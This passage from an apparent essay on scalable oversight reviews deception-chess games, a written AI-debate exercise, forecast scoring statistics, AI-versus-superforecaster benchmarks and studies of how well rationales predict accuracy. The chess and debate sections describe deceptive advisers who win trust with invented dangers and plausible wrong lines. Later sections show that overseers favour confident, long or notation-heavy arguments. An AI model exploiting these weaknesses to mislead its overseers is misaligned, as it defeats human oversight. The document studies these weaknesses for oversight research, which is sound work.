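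*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game, in which Zane was the honest adviser. The player, Alex, had an estimated rating of 800 to 900, and the advisers 1,500 to 1,600. Alex played against the program Komodo 12 at a setting Zane estimated at 1,200 to 1,300. At those ratings, Alex would have been expected to score about 9% without advice. Everyone talked in a shared online chat, and the game took about two and a half hours.

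Alex won, but afterwards assigned a 70% probability to the wrong adviser being the honest one. One of the liars had already confessed, so only two candidates remained. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.49, where lower is better, compared with 0.25 for assigning 50% to each.

Good decisions did not always go with correct identification of the liars, because the first is checked with an engine and the second against the secret role assignments. An honest adviser of amateur strength sometimes recommends bad moves, and the liars recommended mostly good ones in the first half of the game. At move 21, Zane, the honest adviser, supported an active queen move. One of the liars, aphyer, warned that the queen could get trapped and that Zane was probably plotting to help the opponent. Alex trusted aphyer and played a quieter move. Aphyer had made the danger up, but engine analysis later found that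 it was real and that the quiet move was the best one available.

Suspicion also led the players to reject honest advice. Late in the game, Zane recommended pushing a pawn to reach a simple ending that Zane considered won. The others distrusted the idea, and Alex played a different move. Zane wondered afterwards whether an honest adviser should hold back moves that look suspicious, which is the same problem the friendly oracle faces.

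Alex focused on judging the moves and did not try to test the advisers. Alex played only moves that at least one adviser had recommended, and treated agreement among all three as a strong signal. This rule is sound even for someone who knows no chess, because unanimous advice always includes the honest adviser's. Alex also avoided positions that looked risky, even when advisers strongly recommended them.

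In the second game, the player was new to chess and the advisers were rated about 1,900 on Chess.com. The opponent was a weaker setting, Komodo 10, whose official rating of 1,400 Zane thought was somewhat inflated. The player lost. With time running out, the player followed a liar's advice to capture a rook, although the honest adviser insisted it was a terrible blunder, and the opponent took the player's queen on the next move. Afterwards, the player was certain that the adviser who had recommended the capture was lying. The player had not realised there were two liars, but on learning this, correctly named the other with 90% confidence. It is unclear how much of the player's certainty came before the blunder and how much after.

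Zane noticed that the advisers could discuss little beyond the next move or two with a beginner. They fell back on general principles, which made it harder for the honest adviser to justify a recommendation against the other two. Zane also blamed the short time limit and the player's trouble with chess notation. Some forum members objected that these difficulties were part of what the game should measure, since anyone overseeing a much more capable system will also be confused and short of time. That is a fair point about oversight, but these difficulties make the loss hard to interpret, because a beginner who misreads the notation could lose even with three honest advisers.

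### A debate that readers could judge

In November 2023, Richard Willis offered a quicker test in *AI debate* (Willis, 2023). For each of two chess positions, he wrote the arguments of two imaginary AIs, one truthful and one deceptive. Forum readers had to choose between the AIs' recommended moves without using an engine. The debate about one position was fixed in advance. For the other, readers could question both AIs, and Willis wrote the AIs' answers.

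Of the five readers who gave an answer to the fixed debate, three preferred the weaker move. One of the three had a rating of 2,100, well above the level Willis had in mind. Another, who estimated their rating at about 1,450, first sided with the truthful AI but switched after failing to follow its long line of moves. One of the two who chose correctly was only about 60% confident, and had reasoned that the move looked like something Willis had found with a computer, a clue unrelated to the arguments.

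This answer key was also poor. The engine rated one move higher, but both moves left Black better off, and Willis agreed that he should have chosen a position with a bigger difference between the moves.

The open debate had a much clearer answer. The truthful AI's move left White 2 pawns ahead, and the deceptive AI's left White 2 pawns behind. On the curve from the chess data, those positions give White expected scores of 76% and 24%. The reader with the estimated rating of 1,450 questioned both AIs at length, settled on the deceptive one with about 75% confidence and played the losing move. The reader had asked only about replies other than the one that refuted the move, and afterwards admitted to having been far too confident. A reader rated about 1,400 leaned towards the truthful AI in both debates because the deceptive AIs seemed to skip some of the opponent's options.

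Willis wrote for both AIs, so each in effect knew what the other had heard. When the reader bluffed by claiming to distrust both AIs and asking them to compare two other moves, Willis recognized the bluff and acknowledged that truly separate AIs might have answered differently. The open position was also missing a knight until a reader pointed it out.

### Easy to judge, or too small a gap

Alex thought judging a move was much easier than finding one, because the advisers kept suggesting moves that Alex recognised as good but would not have considered alone. If this holds generally, people could oversee systems that are better than they are. Zane raised the possibility that the gap in skill was too small to reveal the problem, and Alex partly agreed. Zane suggested that the effect might vanish if a beginner were judging a world champion's moves.

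The evidence for Alex's reading is mostly Alex's own impression. The win is weak evidence because the program gave away material in the opening and played badly again near the end. Aphyer had also planned to betray Alex later but never got the chance. The tournament players in Lebanon showed no sign that they could tell good advice from bad by its content, but they saw only a number, while Alex could listen to advisers arguing. Opposing advisers may well help. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites experiments on other tasks in which judges were more accurate with two opposing advisers than with one. If opposing advisers do help, the proposal by Miller and colleagues, which has a single adviser, is a harder test than Zane's games, which had three.

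The two readings are compatible. Judging a move could be easier than finding it while the player can follow the reasons, but no easier once the reasons run deeper than the player can calculate. Willis's reader reported losing track after about three moves. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) argues that the lines engines recommend often exceed what most players can handle. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) found that in other oversight games, the weaker side succeeds less often as the rating gap grows. The second chess game seems to fit this pattern, but its decisive blunder could be refuted in a single move, which a beginner with a few quiet minutes might have seen.

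Two games are almost no evidence of how often players can cope with deceptive advisers. With one win in two games, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 1% to 99%. The two games also had different players, advisers and opponents. Zane published no games by the same players without advice, so readers can't tell whether the advice helped or hurt them overall. A useful experiment would need many games per player, with and without advice, and advisers of several strengths.

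Zane planned a more efficient version. In *Suggestions for chess puzzles*, Zane asked for single positions with one clearly best move, too hard for a weak player to solve but easy enough that advisers rated about 2,000 almost always could. Zane preferred positions without a short tactical solution, since players can often check those for themselves. The puzzles would have given many verdicts per hour and a reliable answer key, but Zane later wrote that the project never got beyond two games. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) have since run chess games with AI models in every role. They found that warning the models of a possible liar weakened their play when there was no liar and improved it when there was one.

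## Forecasts scored after the event

Nobody can score a forecast until the outcome is known, and even then luck affects the score. A chess engine avoids both problems because it can score a move without waiting for the game's result. But forecasting deals with elections, wars and company decisions, which are closer than chess moves to what people want an AI system's advice about.

### From a question to a score

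A forecasting question must leave no room for argument about its answer. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, asked whether, before March 15, 2026, OpenAI would file a registration statement with the US securities regulator for a share sale. Anyone can check whether that document exists, but people could disagree about whether a company is "preparing to go public". The rules for deciding the answer are called the *resolution criteria*. Forecasters state a probability, and after the date passes, someone applies the criteria and records a yes or a no.

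The Brier score is then the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) uses a version that counts both outcomes, which doubles every score. Scores from different tournaments can therefore be compared directly only if they use the same version.

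If the true chance of an event is *q* and a forecaster says *p*, the average Brier score over many such questions is

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The first term is due to luck and remains even in a perfect forecaster's score. The second is the forecaster's own error. It disappears only when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a benchmark called ForecastBench, converts the score into a "Brier Index" from 0 to 100%. The institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* warns against reading the index as the share of questions answered correctly. Someone who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time, yet has an index of only 51%.

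The recorded answers are sometimes wrong. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote 1,499 questions and resolved them several months later. About 96% of the questions were verifiable and unambiguous, and the agents resolved about 95% correctly. A 5% error rate matters much more for confident forecasts than for middling ones, where it has little effect. If one answer in twenty is wrong at random, events with a true chance of 99% will be recorded as happening only 94% of the time. A forecaster who correctly says 99% will then have an average Brier score of about 0.058 instead of 0.010 and will look overconfident. An answer key accurate enough to rank today's forecasters could therefore be too inaccurate to rank much better ones.

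### What one outcome can show

Events with a true chance of 70% fail to happen three times in ten, so one such failure doesn't show that an AI system's 70% forecast was wrong, though many people would say it did. Someone who began by thinking that the true chance was equally likely to be 70% or 60% should put 43% on its having been 70% if the event doesn't happen and 54% if it does, so a single outcome does little to show which is right. A very confident forecast is easier to refute. If the candidates are 99% and 70%, a single miss cuts the probability that 99% was right from 50% to about 3%.

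Comparing two forecasters over many questions works better, though slowly. Suppose the true chance is always 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while the other always says 60%. By the formula, the first averages 0.21 and the second 0.22, a gap of 0.01 per question. On any single question, the better forecaster gains 0.07 on the other if the event happens and loses 0.13 if it doesn't. The standard deviation of this difference is 0.092, about nine times the average gap.

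The standard error after *n* questions is 0.092 divided by the square root of *n*. The expected gap of 0.01 equals 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, when *n* is about 320. Even then, the better forecaster would pass the threshold only about half the time, and raising that to 80% takes about 660 questions. After 100 questions, the worse forecaster is still ahead about 12% of the time. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a similar calculation, in which a forecaster with noisy probabilities beats a perfect one in 24% of tournaments with 50 questions.

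The number of questions needed to detect an error is inversely proportional to the square of its size. An error of 30 percentage points takes about 36 questions to detect, while one of 5 points takes about 1,300. It therefore gets harder to tell which forecaster is best as forecasters improve.

All of this assumes that the questions are independent, but real questions often share a cause. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, within the year, and it did. Events that a good forecaster gives a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, so this miss alone proves little. The whole series of misses seems to be much stronger evidence of poor forecasting, but some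 experts suggest counting it as one big error, because AI capabilities rise together.

A lay verdict on a single forecast is harder still to check. If an observer accepts a forecast of 70% that is exactly right, scoring the verdict against the outcome will still count it as wrong three times in ten, so checking verdicts one at a time is mostly uninformative. Researchers can instead show the observer two forecasts for each question, ask which is better, and compare the average score of the chosen forecasts with the average of all the forecasts shown. If the forecasts are 70% and 60% and the true chance is 70%, it would take about 320 questions to distinguish an observer who always chose correctly from one who chose at random. The observer with a *d'* of 0.78 in the earlier example would choose correctly about 71% of the time, and would need more than 1,800 questions.

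### Easy and hard questions

A raw Brier score also depends on which questions a person answers. A perfect forecaster who answers only questions with even odds averages 0.25. Someone who says 80% when the true chance is 95% averages 0.07, which looks far better even though each forecast is off by 15 percentage points. *An IRT forecasting model* argues that plain averages let people raise or lower their apparent expertise by choosing which events to forecast.

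The simplest correction compares each forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a standardised score, which subtracts the group's average from the person's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. A score of 0.20 is good on a question where most people scored 0.30 and bad where most scored 0.10. Item response theory, which test designers use for school exams, estimates each person's skill, how hard each question is, and how well each question separates good forecasters from poor ones. Some versions also allow for timing, because a forecast made a week before the deadline is usually easier than one made three months before.

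These methods need forecasters to have answered some of the same questions, or another way to estimate difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* acknowledges that, on ForecastBench, the newest AI models and the first group of top human forecasters have no questions in common. For questions taken from prediction markets, the benchmark estimates difficulty by how far the market price was from the outcome. This is a reasonable measure, but any error in it carries over into the comparison between people and machines.

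### Judging forecasters by their confidence

Most people who hear a forecast have no scores to go on, only the number itself, the forecaster's manner and often some written reasoning. Bagchi and Ince, whose findings appear in Marginal Revolution's *Observers expect forecasters to show high confidence* (2015), compared reactions to forecasts such as a 70% or a 30% chance that a team would win. People thought that the forecaster who gave the higher number was more confident, was more trustworthy and had analysed the question more thoroughly, and they judged the prediction more accurate. Yet a 30% chance that a team wins is a 70% chance that it doesn't, so the lower number expresses just as much confidence. People seem to judge a forecast by how much probability it gives to the event it names.

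The wording of a forecast can also affect how people judge it after the outcome is known. *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions* covers seven experiments on logically equivalent forecasts, such as a 75% chance that Denver will win the Super Bowl and a 25% chance that Denver will lose. If Denver wins, the first seems more accurate because it mentions the outcome that occurred. An AI system's phrasing alone could therefore affect how accurate it seems, so tests of observers should vary the phrasing.

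The *confidence heuristic* is the tendency to take confidence as a sign of expertise. In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers* (2004), Price and Stone asked people to compare two financial advisers who gave probabilities that stocks would rise. People tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, whose probabilities were more extreme, and to think that adviser knew more than the better calibrated one.

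The heuristic has some basis, because better-informed forecasters can honestly give probabilities closer to 0 or 100%, so among well-calibrated forecasters the more confident ones know more. But an uninformed forecaster can give equally extreme probabilities. Suppose half of all events happen. An informed forecaster who says 90% or 10%, and is on the right side nine times in ten, has an average Brier score of 0.09. A bluffer who picks 90% or 10% at random averages 0.41, which is worse. The two sound equally confident, but after about eight questions the expected gap between their scores reaches 1.96 standard errors. Even a short record is therefore good protection against bluffing, though it can't reliably separate forecasters of similar skill.

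People do use such evidence when they have it. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues found that a witness's error did more damage to their credibility with mock jurors if the witness had been confident about it than if they had been unsure. Sah, Moore and MacCoun found a similar penalty for confident but inaccurate advisers in *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (2013). When information about accuracy was missing or cost money, however, confident advisers were persuasive whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying the records of more confident advisers, whereas an overseer should be more interested in checking them.

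*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that people inclined to reflective thinking saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself was fairly certain. Advisers whose confidence varied from one forecast to the next also seemed more expert. This second cue is reasonable, because a forecaster who says 70% about everything isn't distinguishing between events, but it is just as easy to fake.

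### What a track record can identify

A lay observer can read a ranking of forecasters by accuracy without understanding their forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, used forecasters' track records to identify its *superforecasters*. Atanasov and Himmelstein recommend that anyone who has the resources do the same by recruiting thousands of people, asking them at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keeping the top 2%. Superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

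In a second IARPA competition, 326 active volunteers forecast 188 geopolitical questions between March and November 2018. Before any questions had resolved, intelligence tests, education and thinking style partly predicted who would do well. Once 20 had resolved, people's past accuracy and activity together were a better guide. Until about 40 had resolved, the best single predictor was the number of forecasts a person had made, including updates, which an observer can count without waiting for any outcome.

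The scoring method also made a large difference. After 80 questions, a statistical model based on item response theory, combined with the tests and activity counts, accounted for 57% of the variation in skill on later questions. Replacing that model with a simple standardised score reduced this to 34%.

Twenty questions is far fewer than the 320 calculated above because volunteers in an open tournament range from careless to excellent, and sorting them roughly is much easier than separating a perfect forecaster from one who is off by 10 points. Overseers may often need only the rough sorting. In the Lebanese chess experiment, most of the available gain came from trusting the right adviser. A track record would help an observer choose an adviser, but not pick out a good forecaster's bad forecasts.

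### Whether AI forecasters are superhuman yet

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets. Many other AI systems ranked above superforecasters on questions generated from databases of prices and statistics, where the ability to look up and process a lot of data is a big advantage.

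Human forecasters have objected to the comparison. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the comparison, points out in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from 2024. The superforecasters worked mostly alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although they normally rely heavily on teamwork and updating. A participant quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that with enough AI entries, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. The human benchmark on market questions also rests on only 57 resolved questions.

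The company's other complaint is that the AI systems may be copying market prices. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. A system that repeats the market price can score well without any judgement of its own. It would also be a poor test of oversight, because an observer could check its forecasts by looking up the same price.

Metaculus avoids the old baseline by giving the same new questions to AI systems and to ten of its Pro forecasters, and hiding the Pros' answers from the AI systems. Because the questions are live, the answers can't have been in a model's training data. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the average score of a team of the best bots against the Pro team, shown in the table. Zero means equal performance, and a negative score means that the Pros did better.

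| Season | Bot team's score | Significant win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The gap between the Pros and the bots has almost closed. In the spring, nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot, and in the summer four did. The sample is too small to say which group is ahead. The spring comparison used 99 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −4.87 to 2.37. At that level of noise, a true gap of 1.25 points would take roughly 800 questions to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

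Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition, for the first time. It competed against hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, however, and *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with one of the AI forecasting companies, compares such results to exhibition matches.

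On short-term questions, the best AI forecasters are about as good as the best human forecasters, and there is no solid evidence yet that they are better. They already outperform the typical lay person. By October 2025, before most of these gains, the median member of the public ranked 22nd on ForecastBench. Forecasting can therefore be used for sandwiching experiments, with superforecasters as the experts, but it can't yet show what happens when an AI is better than every person.

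Parity on these questions may not extend to the forecasts that decisions depend on. An overseer considering a policy wants to know what will happen if the government adopts it and what will happen if it doesn't. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute believe the systems have since improved but still trail superforecasters. Forecasts over many years are largely untested because researchers would have to wait that long for the answers. For questions of cause and effect, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see how the outcomes differ.

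## Whether persuasive forecast rationales come with accurate forecasts

People often judge an analyst's report or a chatbot's advice by its reasons because a written rationale, unlike a track record, is available at once and deals with the forecast in question. This works only if persuasive rationales tend to come with accurate forecasts. Researchers can check this in forecasting tournaments, where people explain their forecasts before anyone knows the outcome.

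*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that in one large tournament, forecasters' ratings of other people's rationales were only very weakly related to the accuracy of the individual forecasts. The relationship was stronger in a later experiment, but the ratings always predicted a forecaster's overall accuracy better than the accuracy of a single forecast.

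### Sixty patterns in 55,463 rationales

The data come from the Good Judgment Project's forecasters in the IARPA tournament of 2011 to 2015. They wrote 424,764 rationales, but many were useless for this purpose. For example, the stock phrase "Affirming prior forecast" appears more than 37,000 times. Karvetski and colleagues kept each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words. This left 55,463 rationales, each with its forecast, on 368 questions. Half of these rationales were no longer than 35 words.

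The researchers described sixty patterns of reasoning, which they call *Explanation Quality Markers*, and predicted how each would relate to accuracy. They expected forecasts to be better when the rationale showed "Statistical Reasoning", which means using past cases or data, and worse when it showed "Simplification Bias", which means reducing a complicated situation to a simplistic view. They predicted no relationship for "Causal Reasoning", which means naming the forces that will drive the outcome. Causal reasoning appeared in 77% of the rationales, and statistical reasoning in only 19%.

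GPT-4o, a language model, received the question, the probability and the rationale, and scored each pattern 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). Ten patterns were too rare to use. To combine the other fifty into one number, the researchers used LASSO, a form of regression that gives each pattern a weight and drops those that add little. They fitted the weights on four fifths of the questions, scored the rationales on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every rationale had a *pattern score*. For single forecasts, a match between the reasons and the stated probability counted most in a rationale's favour, and extreme confidence counted most against it.

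The total is more trustworthy than the results for individual patterns. Totals from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted accuracy about as well as GPT-4o's. But when the researchers asked GPT-4o about one pattern at a time in a sample of 500 rationales, it reported a clear mismatch between reasons and forecast in 497 of them, which it had not done when given the full list of patterns.

Karvetski and colleagues measured accuracy in two ways. For a single forecast, they took the median of the previous 11 people's forecasts on the question and subtracted the forecaster's Brier score from the median's. If the median was 60%, the forecaster said 80% and the event happened, the result is 0.16 − 0.04, or +0.12. If the event didn't happen, it is 0.36 − 0.64, or −0.28. For a forecaster's whole season, they standardised the forecaster's average daily score on each question and averaged the results. This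 measure covers only people who gave rationales on at least ten questions. It also rewards updating, which the single-forecast measure does not.

The pattern score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and at 0.51 with the accuracy of forecasters. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) Older text-analysis tools, which mostly count words of different kinds, had correlations of 0.06 and 0.39.

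### How luck limits the correlations

Luck limits how high the correlation can go, so 0.19 is less poor than it sounds. In the earlier example, every event has a true chance of 70%, and half the forecasts are 70% and half are 60%. If the crowd's median is 65%, even a judge who could always tell the perfect forecasts from the others would give verdicts that correlate at only 0.11 with the accuracy of single forecasts. If each forecaster answers ten independent questions and the judge looks at averages, the correlation rises to 0.33. With fifty questions it reaches 0.61. Averaging out luck is the main reason the correlations for forecasters are so much higher than those for single forecasts.

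Bigger errors raise the limit. If the bad forecasts in this example are 40% instead of 60%, and the median is 55%, the perfect judge's correlation on single forecasts is 0.31.

If scores and accuracy both followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.19 would mean that the higher-scoring of two rationales came with the more accurate forecast about 56% of the time, and a correlation of 0.51 would mean about 67%. These percentages are rough because Brier scores don't follow a bell curve.

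The pattern score was much better at finding bad forecasts than at finding excellent ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the rationales into nine equal groups by score. Forecasts in the lowest group did worse than the crowd by 0.13 on average, and those in the third-lowest group by 0.04. Accuracy improved by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and by 0.02 across the top three.

Part of the explanation is probably that errors are squared, so moving a forecast from 40 points off to 30 points off lowers the average penalty by 0.07, while removing a final error of 10 points lowers it by only 0.01. Sloppy reasoning is also visible in a rationale, for example when it relies on a gut feeling or presents a single cause as the whole story. But forecasts of 70% and 60% can come with the same facts, weighed with the same care.

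A superhuman forecaster would presumably write few obviously careless rationales, so overseers could infer little about accuracy from the quality of nearly all of them. They could still reject the occasional dreadful rationale, but that would not help much with well-argued mistakes.

When an observer has a forecaster's track record, it predicts that person's later accuracy better than the pattern score does. In a comparison across seasons, past accuracy had an average correlation of 0.70 with later accuracy, compared with 0.55 for the pattern score. For single forecasts, the pattern score did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.16 compared with 0.13 for past accuracy. The researchers also tried to improve a crowd's forecast by keeping only the best ten or twenty of the first thirty forecasts on a question. The gains were clearest when they selected people by past accuracy or by the overall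 quality of their rationales, while selecting individual forecasts by their own rationales did little.

### Ratings by fellow forecasters

In the tournament's final season, the organisers showed some of the rationales as tips to forecasters on a parallel platform who had already made their own forecasts on the same questions. These forecasters saw each rationale but not the probability, and rated its usefulness from 1 to 5 against a checklist from the project's training, which recommends, for instance, looking for comparable past cases and allowing for unlikely events. Karvetski and colleagues analysed 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales on 87 questions. They also scored the same rationales with weights fitted only on earlier seasons.

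The average rating had a correlation of 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with 0.23 for the pattern score. At 0.07, choosing the better-rated of two rationales would pick the more accurate forecast about 52% of the time. For forecasters, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.50. That smaller gap could be due to chance, because only 141 people had enough rated rationales. Lowering the minimum from ten rationales to five raised the number of people to 242 and gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.48, a statistically significant difference.

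The comparison on single forecasts is unfair to the readers because GPT-4o had the probability and they did not. A reader who finds a strong case that talks will fail can't tell whether the writer put the chance of success at 5% or 40%, and that number is the only part of the forecast the Brier score uses. The match between reasons and probability was the most helpful pattern in the model, so the missing number may explain much of the gap.

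Readers also disagreed with one another a lot. When the researchers reduced the scale to "above 3" and "3 or below", pairs of readers agreed on 69% of rationales. But disagreement can't explain the weak correlation between ratings and accuracy, because each rationale had about 11 ratings on average, and averaging cancels most of the individual differences. Given the reported correlation of 0.33 between pairs of readers, the usual formula for averaged ratings gives a reliability of roughly 0.85 out of 1. The readers as a group therefore had a fairly stable opinion of each rationale, but it had little to do with accuracy. A single reader's rating would have had an even weaker correlation with accuracy, about 0.04.

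Readers tended to prefer longer rationales, with a correlation of 0.62 between average rating and the square root of the word count. Using the square root makes extra words matter less as a text grows, so going from 25 words to 100 counts as much as going from 100 to 225. Yet length had a correlation of −0.03 with the accuracy of these forecasts, and practically none in the full set of 55,463. Only one of the sixty patterns, the use of verifiable facts, correlated more strongly with higher ratings than length did.

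Readers were mostly right about which features of a rationale went with accurate forecasts. They tended to give higher ratings for concrete reasoning and attention to the time remaining, and lower ratings for gut feelings, vague generalities and one-sided evidence. Accuracy varied with these features in the same directions, but readers misjudged how much each feature should count. In a regression that included all the patterns and length, extreme confidence had the largest weight in predicting accuracy, a negative one, but a weight close to zero in predicting readers' ratings. Length had the largest weight in predicting ratings and a slightly negative weight in predicting accuracy.

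Forecasters who wrote longer rationales tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.24 in the full data. They may be more diligent, which would help explain why ratings that depend heavily on length still identify good forecasters fairly well. But length doesn't help an observer judge whether a particular forecast is sound.

### A second test, with different questions

The tournament's outcomes were public long before GPT-4o was trained, so they could have leaked into its scoring of the rationales. If its training data showed that an event never happened, the model might have scored rationales that predicted the event more harshly. Karvetski and colleagues therefore applied the old weights to a newer experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its questions resolved in the summer of 2025, well after the model's knowledge cutoff of October 2023.

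The 24 questions asked for quantities, so forecasters gave three values rather than a probability. They thought the true figure had a 25% chance of falling below the first value, a 50% chance of falling below the second and a 75% chance of falling below the third. The researchers ranked these forecasts by accuracy within each question. Participants later rated, from 1 to 5, how helpful one another's rationales were for updating their own forecasts. The analysis covers 42,809 rationales.

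| Correlation with accuracy | Human ratings | Pattern score |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 tournament season, single forecasts | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 2014–15 tournament season, forecasters | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2025 experiment, single forecasts | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 2025 experiment, forecasters | 0.33 | 0.46 |

Human readers now did as well as the pattern score on single forecasts, or slightly better. The difference is statistically significant if each rationale counts as separate evidence, but all the rationales on a question share one outcome, and there were only 24 outcomes. The pattern score did clearly better than the readers on forecasters.

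It isn't clear why the readers improved so much, since the two studies had different questions, readers, forecasts and instructions. Less luck in the scoring can't fully explain it, because that should have helped the pattern score too, unless weights from the old tournament suited the new questions badly. Asking readers what would help them update may work better than asking whether a rationale follows a checklist. The improvement does show that readers can do better than a correlation of 0.07. They still favoured longer rationales, though. The square root of length had a correlation of 0.53 with the helpfulness ratings, higher than any of the sixty patterns.

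These readers were forecasters judging other forecasters, often on questions they had worked on themselves, and there was no large capability gap between readers and writers. Lay readers with no forecasting experience would probably do worse, especially if the writer knew far more than they did.

### From usefulness to persuasion

A rationale can be useful without being persuasive, for example if it confirms what the reader already thought or contains a fact that leads them to the opposite conclusion. A rationale can also persuade with a single vivid claim but score poorly on a checklist. The helpfulness ratings from 2025 come closest to measuring persuasion, but they record what readers said about the rationale, not how much they changed their forecasts.

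*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) describes a more direct approach by Schwartz and colleagues in 2017. They gave one group of forecasters another group's justifications as tips and judged each tip by how well it persuaded readers to update. The tournament readers in the study by Karvetski and colleagues could also revise their forecasts after rating a tip, but the analysis does not cover those revisions.

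Even a full record of how readers changed their forecasts would need careful scoring, because a rationale can move readers in the right direction but so far that their forecasts become less accurate. Suppose the true chance of an event is 60% and a reader starts at 50%. The reader's expected Brier score improves if the rationale moves them to anywhere between 50% and 70%, is unchanged at 70%, and worsens beyond that. If a forecaster argues for 90% and fully convinces the reader, the reader's expected score worsens by 0.08.

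A proper test would use many questions. For each rationale, it would record the writer's forecast and the reader's forecasts before and after reading it, then score all three once the question resolves. This would show whether accurate writers are more persuasive and whether being persuaded makes readers' forecasts more accurate.

### Choosing the better of two rationales

Readers do better when they compare two rationales for the same problem and its answer doesn't depend on luck. In *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023) collected 279 rationales from teams of 5 to 21 people who had 48 hours to work on 17 problems. The researchers then showed pairs of rationales to 218 untrained online workers and asked which team had justified its answer better. When the two answers differed in accuracy, the workers chose the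 rationale behind the more accurate one 62.2% of the time.

Six experts, who had advanced training in logic or the psychology of reasoning and had taught logic, scored 74.4%. They judged only nine of the problems, chosen to suit their expertise. In a separate analysis of the rationales that both groups had judged on those nine problems, the workers scored 66% and the experts 76%, so the real difference is closer to 10 points than 12. *Measuring Quality of General Reasoning* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2022), an earlier analysis of the project, counted the majority's choice for each pair and got 68% for the workers and 78% for the experts.

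Most of the problems were tests of reasoning, and the averages hide enormous differences between them:

| Problem | Workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a visual pattern | 98% | 93% |
| Criticising an argument | 87% | 96% |
| Understanding a text | 69% | 87% |
| Working out where and when a photo was taken | 60% | 65% |
| A puzzle about probabilities | 52% | 44% |
| Predicting the next move in a real game of checkers | 52% | Not tested |
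| Estimating the number of candies in a jar | 51% | Not tested |

On the easiest problems, workers could probably solve the puzzle themselves and pick the team that agreed with them. That is a good way to judge an answer, but someone overseeing a system that can solve problems they can't is unable to use it. Workers did no better than chance on the two problems most like forecasting, the checkers move and the jar, where the information provided doesn't settle the answer.

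The probability puzzle shows how an impressive rationale can support a wrong answer. A person is equally likely to come from group A or group B, each with 100 members. In group A 20% have a flying licence, and in group B 60% do. If the person has no licence, how likely are they to belong to group A? One team counted the people without a licence, 80 in group A and 40 in group B, and correctly answered 80 out of 120, or 67%. Another team wrote out Bayes' theorem in full notation but used the figures for people who *have* a licence, and got 25%. A reader who can't follow the algebra could easily think the second answer was more expert. Only 7% of the answers to this problem were right, and even the experts chose the more accurate side less than half the time.

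Readers agreed with each other more often than they were right, which points to the same weakness. Workers agreed 71% of the time and were right 62% of the time, while experts agreed 81% of the time and were right 74% of the time. This gap can arise only if readers tended to prefer the worse rationale in some pairs, or if they shared preferences between equally accurate answers, which the agreement rates also include. In either case, readers shared some idea of a good rationale that was partly separate from whether its answer was right.

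Length was a reasonable cue in this study. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.27 on the nine shared problems, compared with 0.34 for the workers' choices and 0.41 for the experts'. On a puzzle with a definite solution, a longer text may contain more of the working. An observer who learned from such puzzles to trust detailed explanations would apply that habit to forecasts, where it is of little use.

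The workers took a median of only nine seconds per choice, though they had usually read both rationales before. More time or the option of checking a claim might have helped.

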